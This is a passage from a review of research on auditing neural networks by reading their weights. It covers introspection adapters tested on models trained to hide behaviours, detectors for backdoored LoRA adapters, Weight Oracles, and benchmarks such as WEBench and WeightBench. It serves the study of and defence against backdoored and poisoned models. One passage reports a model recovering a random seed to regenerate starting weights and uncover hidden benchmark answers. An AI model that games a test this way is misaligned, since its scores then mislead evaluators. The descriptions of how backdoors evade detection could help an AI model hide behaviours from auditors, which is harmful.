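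Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model and more varied behaviours. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide a worrying behaviour, even under direct questioning. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. But the adapter often reported behaviours from its own training set that the tested model did not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter missed some of their seven planted behaviours and consistently named wrong ones instead. Their own method made about half as many false reports, but it needs the fine-tuning data.

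It isn't clear that any of these adapters read weights. The weight change is part of the model that answers the question, so the adapter may be reading the activations that the change produces. Goel and colleagues leave this open. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding just one fixed vector to a single layer's activations more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A fixed vector can hardly decode a weight matrix, so the information must already have been fairly accessible in the activations.

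To discourage invented answers, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, trained their model to report that empty and random weight changes contained nothing. They also worded the questions to give no hint of the subject. When the model made 100 attempts to describe each new weight change, at least one was right for 16% of behaviours and 2% of facts. These figures suggest that the much higher scores of Goel and colleagues depended on the narrow range of possible answers.

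### Screening adapters without running them

People often share LoRA adapters separately from the base model. An adapter is already a weight change, so an auditor can examine it without subtracting anything. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer. One is the share of the total strength that belongs to the strongest direction:

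σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Because a backdoor links a simple trigger to a simple response, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected its weight change to be concentrated in few directions. One measure of this concentration is the strength of the strongest direction divided by the sum of all the strengths, which is 0.8 for strengths of 8, 1 and 1, but 0.4 for strengths of 4, 3 and 3. For each of three base models, a simple classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters sorted 100 new ones without a mistake.

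The new adapters contained the same two types of backdoor as the training set. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such detectors work on other types. It measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a different collection of adapters, a five-number version of the detector scored between 0.37 and 0.64, even when the type of backdoor was the same in training and testing. The paper's own detector, which calculates statistics for each attention head in several layers, scored at least 0.998 on the type it was trained on and from 0.60 to almost 1 on other types.

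### Weight Oracles

Without a base model, it is harder to tell which directions are new. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this by decomposing the weights of five backdoored models directly. By the end of the answer, their monitor had flagged every attack on two of the models, but only 43–45% of attacks on two others and 7% on the fifth. They had relaxed the monitor to allow about 10% false positives, so it did no better than chance on the fifth model.

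Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about a network from its raw weights, without a base model to compare it with. The networks are transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the embeddings, which the oracle doesn't receive. Each network sorts four-token sequences into ten classes. A learned layer converts every row of every matrix into a vector that Qwen 2.5 3B can take as an input token. Unlike general-purpose language models that read weights as they are, the oracle is trained specifically for this task.

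Kabra and colleagues first tested whether the language model could compute a network's output from its weights. Its accuracy plateaued at 45% when it had to simulate an MLP layer in one pass, a level it could reach while ignoring the MLP weights. When it only had to multiply vectors by matrices, and ordinary code handled the other steps, its accuracy on new networks reached 99%.

For the audit, Kabra and colleagues trained the oracle on some 4,400 networks, using 17 questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" Many had harmless anomalies, such as enlarged matrices, added noise or neurons set to zero, but none had a deliberate backdoor. The test set contained 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. They combined the oracle's answers to 13 questions into one score and compared it with two fixed statistics: the overall size of the weights, and a measure of how strong and concentrated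 the attention head's value and output matrices are. The table gives the AUROC for each type of backdoor.

| Backdoor | Overall size | Attention statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to keep the statistics normal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, trained 50 times more weakly | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

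The networks make their prediction at the last position, so a trigger in first position has to act through attention, which leaves traces in the value and output matrices. A trigger in last position can largely bypass attention, and the attention statistic then does little better than guessing. The oracle is slightly worse than this statistic in the first row but much better in the last two. If the 50 backdoored networks were divided about evenly, each row depends on only about a dozen, so small differences mean little.

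On a separate set with only first-position triggers, the oracle scored 0.93. It caught 94% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. At those rates, if only ten of 1,000 networks had a backdoor, it would flag about nine of the ten and 198 clean ones, so fewer than one in twenty flagged networks would have a backdoor.

The test backdoors also resembled one of the "harmless" anomalies in training, a network that gives a certain class whenever a particular token appears in any position. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a smaller detector, trained on the same anomalies, would do as well as a language model.

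The oracle seems to recognise statistical signs of backdoors rather than how they work. When Kabra and colleagues started its training from the version that could simulate networks, its overall AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73. AUROC rose to 0.97 for first-position triggers but fell to 0.50 for weakly trained backdoors. Being able to simulate a network evidently didn't help the oracle find most backdoors.

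### Finding the behaviour and its trigger

An auditor who learns that a model is unusual still doesn't know what the model does differently or on which input. For example, the oracle may output "yes" for whether a network has an input-specific shortcut, but it doesn't identify the token that triggers the shortcut or the class the network then predicts.

Weights sometimes reveal a behaviour learned in fine-tuning. Some of the adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined make a model output "HACKED". The researchers looked for this word by converting the strongest direction in one matrix into scores for tokens. A token from the word ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the adapter's training examples contained the attack, but it was usually missing from the top 20 when only 1% did.

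The trigger is harder to find. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, they got none of 100 codes right for any of five models. They suspect this task is inherently harder because a model only has to produce some version of a behaviour to reveal it, whereas finding the trigger means working backwards through whatever part of the network detects it. Shenoy and colleagues found a similar limit in models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. Their adapter could often report that a model would comply with harmful requests, but it never mentioned the cipher.

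A description of the behaviour can still make the search for a trigger easier. A tester who knew the hidden topic, and knew that the trigger was a three-digit code, could try all 1,000 codes and see which one brings the topic up. Such a search won't always be possible. Kabra and colleagues cite a theoretical result that some backdoors can be hidden so well that no feasible method could trigger them.

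## Language models that read raw weights

Kabra and colleagues trained their Weight Oracle on thousands of networks to answer questions about raw weights. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a general-purpose language model can work with raw weights without such training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to work out what those networks had learned, repair them, or write new ones from scratch. They call this weight-space programming.

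Their experiments differ in what Astra was allowed to do besides look at the weights. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorts them by the strength of their evidence. These are the ones that involve reading or editing a trained network and bear most directly on what weights reveal:

| Task | Tools | Runs of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game that a small network plays | None | None | 4 of 4 right |
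| Find the copying heads in three small language models | Python | None | All found, with no false positives |
| Tell which of two language models is sycophantic | Python | None | 0 of 4 right |
| The same, with attention patterns | Python | On texts that Astra chose | 3 of 3 right |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | Python | At most 50 | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The copying heads are good evidence because Takehi and colleagues could compare Astra's answers with the heads' measured behaviour. Astra found the heads by multiplying weight matrices. This is the standard method from Elhage and colleagues, and the prompt had not mentioned it. Maier points out that Astra's use of a published human technique fits badly with the post's suggestion that these abilities may exceed what we expect from people.

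Astra could identify the sycophantic model, meaning the one that tended to agree with the user, only after it was given attention patterns, which are activations rather than weights. Even that result is weak, because Astra chose between two models three times, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

### What the first layer gives away

The game networks have about 17,000 weights each. Their input is a 10-by-10 board with five channels, and the prompt included a description of what each channel shows: the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles or the previous frame. Each of the 500 inputs connects to 32 units, so 16,000 of the weights each apply to one square and one channel whose meaning is known.

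Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned these weights into a picture with three lines of Python. For each input, the program calculates the overall size of its 32 outgoing weights,

√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

and colours the square accordingly. In the agent channel of the network for Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, the large values form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Goedecke thinks a person could recognise most of the games from such pictures. Astra's achievement was to do the arithmetic without running any code.

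The pictures are clear because training leaves an input's weights at their small starting values if the input is never active, as happened with inputs 9 and 10 in Ramsey and colleagues' Network A. Each picture is therefore close to a record of where one kind of object appeared during training.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, 2026) repeated the experiment three times with Astra and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both models named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so the answers came from the weights, not the wording of the prompt.

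The researchers then trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes. Astra found the holes and named the game in all three attempts. An earlier network, trained more briefly, used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra concluded that the agent catches a mole by stepping on it, when the agent has to choose the action that normally does nothing.

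In another game, the agent is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra described the movement almost exactly, but it called the game Frogger every time and never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. The network's weights may not contain that information, because a network can learn to dodge bullets without representing where they come from.

Astra sometimes used more than the layout. In a shooting game where the agent never leaves the middle row, the actions "up" and "down" still had strong, specialised weights. In one of three attempts, Astra correctly inferred, with 64% confidence, that these actions fire shots.

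### Guessing from familiar datasets

A network's shape can also suggest what it classifies, even without reading its weights. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of photographs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, so a network with inputs of that size and ten outputs looks like a CIFAR-10 classifier. Ahmed tested how far Claude Opus 5.5 relies on such clues. He gave the model all the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 per network. The model had no tools and could not run the networks.

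The language model correctly identified CIFAR-10 as the training dataset for both classifiers trained on it, with 90% and 92% confidence. It had detected a real pattern in the last layer, where many weights have one sign for outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and the opposite sign for the other six. In the dataset's usual class order, those four outputs correspond to vehicles and the rest to animals.

Ahmed then tried two controls on one of these classifiers:

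| Weights | Classifier's accuracy | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.36% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Vehicles moved to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 | 82.37% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| Values shuffled within each array | 7.78% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |

With the outputs reordered, the model still grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 together. But it named the classes by their usual positions, so it mislabeled automobile and truck as deer and horse, and its interpretations of all nine class pairs were wrong. With the values shuffled, it correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing. It still guessed CIFAR-10, partly because that dataset is common, and did not detect that the weights had been scrambled.

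The names could not have come from the weights directly. A network computes the same thing whether people call its third output "bird" or "airplane", so a reader has to infer the names from the kinds of image each output responds to. The model seems to have skipped this step. It said with 70% confidence that a network classified photographs of animals, when the network actually classified satellite images, with 99.57% accuracy. It identified one output as "frog" because a "dark green" feature counted towards that output. The output actually stands for trees, which are also what the feature responds to most.

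The model was better at arithmetic. A normalization layer stores a running estimate of the variance of its inputs, which starts at 1. By default, each training step keeps 90% of the old estimate and adds 10% of the newly measured variance. Where the measured variance is small, the estimate after three steps is about 0.9³ = 0.729. From such values, the model correctly calculated that two networks had trained for only about three steps.

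It also correctly identified one dataset as black and white, although the prompt described the inputs as red, green and blue. If the three channels are always identical, training changes their weights by identical amounts, so the differences between those weights keep their starting values. Each unit has 27 inputs, so the starting weights lie between −1/√27 and 1/√27 and can differ by at most 0.385. No difference in the network exceeded this limit. However, Ahmed found that two networks trained on colour photographs of food also stayed within it, so this evidence did not establish that the dataset was black and white.

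Most of these tests were single runs. Ahmed also acknowledges that following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader, so the results don't rule out that the model could trace a computation from input to output.

### Fifty runs behind one edit

Takehi and colleagues' most widely discussed result is an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Astra could analyse the model's weights in Python and run the model up to 50 times on practice problems. Astra found that the model often got stuck repeating itself, and traced this to a direction that the MLPs of two layers write to the residual stream. It then subtracted this direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

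On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%. The score on an instruction-following test also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely gets stuck, the mathematics score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues say that the edit removes an obstacle and doesn't add mathematical ability.

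Goedecke argues that a competent researcher would have used much the same method. Astra wrote four pairs of texts, measured which weights contributed to the repetition, reduced them and tested the result. The method combined reading weights, observing activations, and trial and error. More runs did not always help. Maier notes that the score was only 14.1% with 25 runs, and that Takehi and colleagues tried each budget once.

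Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the search three times on the same model, again with 50 requests to run it. The unedited model scored 8.35% in their tests.

| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

All three searches changed the output matrix of the MLP in layer 23. The first changed a single column, apparently the outgoing weights of one neuron. The third achieved nearly the same gain by changing almost 2,000 times as many weights, so a successful edit does not identify a unique cause of the repetition.

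Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches on seven kinds of task and two model sizes. In six of the searches, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm that an edit helped. The larger model, with 9 billion weights, already scored 97.70% on MATH-500, and the edit tested on it lowered this to 97.35%.

### When the weights determine the answer

These experiments involve few networks, so it is hard to tell which kinds of question a language model can answer from weights. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) addressed this with WEBench, a collection of 210 tasks on small networks. Astra was allowed to write programs to analyse the weights and to run a network up to 50 times, but not to train anything or to choose its answer by fitting a network's outputs.

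Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances, or 83%. The results depend heavily on what determines the right answer:

| What determines the answer | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 0 |
| The weights and a statistical model given in the task | 256 of 271 | 15 |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | 514 of 742 | 228 |

The weights of the two-unit network in the first section showed when unit h2 acts, but not how often. Similarly, a classifier's weights determine its answer for any photograph, but its accuracy depends on which photographs it is given. This is probably only part of the explanation for the results. Every network supplied in the last row's tasks came from training, whereas Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani used a program to construct many of the networks in the other rows. Astra passed all 478 instances that had these constructed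 networks.

One task used constructed recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step and feed their activations into the next one. Astra had to work out how many steps each of four outputs takes to repeat. The networks contain counters, and two ReLU units are enough to make one. For a counter that repeats every three steps, the new values r′ and p′ are

r′ = ReLU(r + 1 − 3p), p′ = ReLU(r − 3p)

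| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit r does the counting, and p gives a pulse at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on.

Suppose another unit responds only when two counters pulse together. If one pulses at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the other at steps 3, 9, 15 and so on, they first pulse together at step 9, and then every 12 steps, because 12 is the smallest number divisible by both 4 and 6. But if the second counter pulses at steps 2, 8, 14 and so on, they never pulse together, because the first pulses only at odd steps.

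The Chinese remainder theorem gives the general rule. Pulses that start at step a and repeat every m steps coincide with pulses that start at step b and repeat every n steps only if the greatest common divisor of m and n divides a − b. If it does, they coincide at intervals equal to the least common multiple of m and n. One can therefore prove from the weights that a unit will never respond, while running the network only shows that it hasn't responded yet.

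In one of the test networks, two counters had periods of 152 and 428, so they met every 16,264 steps. Each meeting advanced a chain of four more counters, and the last output repeated after

16,264 × 488 × 234 × 66 × 220 = 26,966,815,349,760 steps

Each permitted run covered 1,024 steps, but watching one full cycle would take about ten months at a million steps per second. Astra solved all 20 instances without running the network. It first rescaled the units until every weight was a whole number, to make the counters recognisable. This rescaling doesn't change the function a ReLU network computes.

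These networks resemble compiled programs more than trained networks do, because someone designed them around a readable procedure. Goworek and colleagues found something similar in a Breakout network that Astra had written. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the network back into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

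### When the answer depends on photographs

Astra did much worse on a task that looks simple. It had to rewrite the final layer of a classifier that recognises 20 breeds of cat and dog, so that the classifier would instead predict ten new classes, each combining two breeds that look alike. The final layer receives 128 features and has one row of weights per class. In all ten attempts, Astra gave each new class the average of the two old rows, or something close to it, and submitted the result without testing it. All ten failed, although Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani score only nine of them.

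The example has two features, dark ears and stripes. The first breed's row is (6, 0) and the second's is (0, 6). Averaging the rows gives (3, 3), and taking the larger weight in each position gives (6, 6). The table adds a photograph that shows both features.

| Photograph | First breed's score | Second breed's score | Score with averages | Score with larger weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark ears only | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
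| Stripes only | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If some other class scores 4 on the first photograph, it loses to the original classifier's 6 but beats the average. The average is lower than the stronger breed's score by half the difference between the two breeds' scores, so it does worst where the classifier recognised one breed most clearly. The larger weights never give too low a score, because the features come from a ReLU and can't be negative. They passed on eight of the ten networks. But they can give too high a score, as the last row shows, and then wrongly include photographs of other breeds. Which error matters more depends on which features occur together in real photographs.

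When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani added a sentence to the task saying that the features are never negative, Astra chose the larger weights in every attempt and passed eight out of ten. One can learn this fact about the features from the architecture, so Astra had earlier failed to use information it already had.

Other failures came from an unchecked assumption that certain ReLUs made no difference. This was true in one task, where Astra had to merge the final parts of two classifiers into a smaller one. Astra noticed that about 110 of the 128 hidden units in each part had no negative weights or biases and never received negative inputs, so their ReLUs never changed anything. It could therefore replace them all with a few units that compute the same linear function, and it passed all 70 instances. In a different merging task, Astra judged from artificial images that the ReLUs of certain units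 made no difference, but in one failed merge, all 83 of these units received negative inputs on real photographs. Restoring their ReLUs turned accuracy losses of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points into gains of 1.0 and 0.25.

The weights don't contain the answers to some questions about photographs. Suppose a photograph has features h1 and h2, the right class scores h1, and a rival class scores h2 + 1. An edit changes the right class's score to 2·h1 − 2·h2.

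| Features (h1, h2) | Rival's score | Right class before the edit | Right class after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0) | 1 | 0.75 (loses) | 1.5 (wins) |
| (3, 1.8) | 2.8 | 3 (wins) | 2.4 (loses) |

The edit corrects one photograph and spoils the other, so whether it improves accuracy depends on how common each kind is.

However, a trained network can also store information about its data. In another task, Astra had to adapt a classifier to photographs in which some of the colour values were missing, without seeing any photographs. The first normalization layer stores the variance of each unit's output over the training photographs. Suppose that one unit reads red, another green and a third their sum, with stored variances of 4, 1 and 7. If c is the covariance of red and green, then

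7 = 4 + 1 + 2c

so c = 1. The best linear estimate of a missing green value then rises by c/4 = 0.25 for each unit of red. Astra solved a larger version of this problem, with 96 equations and 78 unknowns, and passed 49 of 50 instances.

### A newer model on the same tasks

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also tested seven other language models on 30 instances from ten tasks, choosing those on which Astra had done worst. The table shows the commercial models.

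| Model | Passed, all 30 instances | Passed, 15 instances with unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 60% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97% | 14 |

Choosing Astra's worst results exaggerates the gap, because some of them were probably bad luck. Astra passed 59% of all scored instances of the same ten tasks. But GPT-6.2 Astra solved 16 of the 17 instances that its predecessor had failed, with the same weights and under the same rules.

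Those failures were therefore limits of one model, not of weight reading itself. WEBench's scoring rule supports this, because it counts a miss as a failure only if someone has demonstrated a permitted solution for that instance. None of the 228 failures on unseen data can therefore show that the task was impossible. A real limit is more likely to be among another 149 misses, which the benchmark leaves out because nobody has demonstrated a solution, though some may have one. Counting them as failures would lower Astra's overall pass rate from 83% to 76%.

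The passes also don't all show what weights reveal on their own, because the rules permit 50 runs. Astra made no runs in 570 of its 1,218 passes. On tasks that depended on unseen data, it failed 41% of the instances where it made no runs and 20% of those where it made at least one. The tasks differed, so this doesn't establish that the runs helped.

A right answer can also come from an accident in how the files were made. In early versions of some tasks, training had left a few weights at their random starting values. Astra tried to recover the random number generator's seed from these weights on 25 instances and succeeded on 15. It could then regenerate the starting weights and find the hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these results and rebuilt the tasks. On the rebuilt version of one task, which involved naming a classifier's shuffled outputs, Astra's passes fell from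 four out of five to none.

### Larger networks

The largest network in WEBench has about 2.4 million weights, and none of the networks is a large language model. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) covers a wider range, from networks with 2,000 weights to language models with 7 billion. Its reading tasks forbid running the network. This is hard to enforce, because a program that multiplies weights by made-up activations is running the network. The benchmark's software therefore traces the arithmetic in each program and looks for sequences that amount to a forward pass.

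Scores range from 0 to 1, with deductions for side effects, large edits and heavy use of the permitted runs:

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Read weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Write a network | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repair a network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognise an impossible edit | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compress a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

GPT-6.1 Sol attempted only nine of the 13 repair tasks. All the scores are lower bounds, because runs that the software flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them. The results for impossible edits are particularly relevant to reading, because a model had to decide whether a language model lacks an ability or has it but is blocked from using it, as Qwen was by its repetition. On this task, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as random guessing. Marasini and colleagues conclude that current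 models can read small networks but cannot yet reliably repair language models.

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could find a poisoned language model by reading files of weights, without running any code. They trained pairs of models with 190 million weights, one clean and one that produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra picked the poisoned model in all ten attempts when the poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout training, and in seven of ten when they came only at the end. Someone guessing would get seven or more right about one time in six.

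In the model poisoned throughout training, Astra detected every time that the embeddings of some rare tokens had moved away from their starting values. It identified these tokens as the trigger, but the changes probably came from the planted response, which was gibberish drawn from the whole vocabulary, including rare tokens. In the model poisoned only at the end, Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the token that ends a text, and wrongly reported that the model had learned to stop early. It never found the trigger keyword in either model.

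The researchers also gave Astra pairs of adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, one harmless and one that made the model lie or run a scam. Astra chose the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases but could not describe what that adapter did. When the malicious adapter had a backdoor instead, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning effort setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing.
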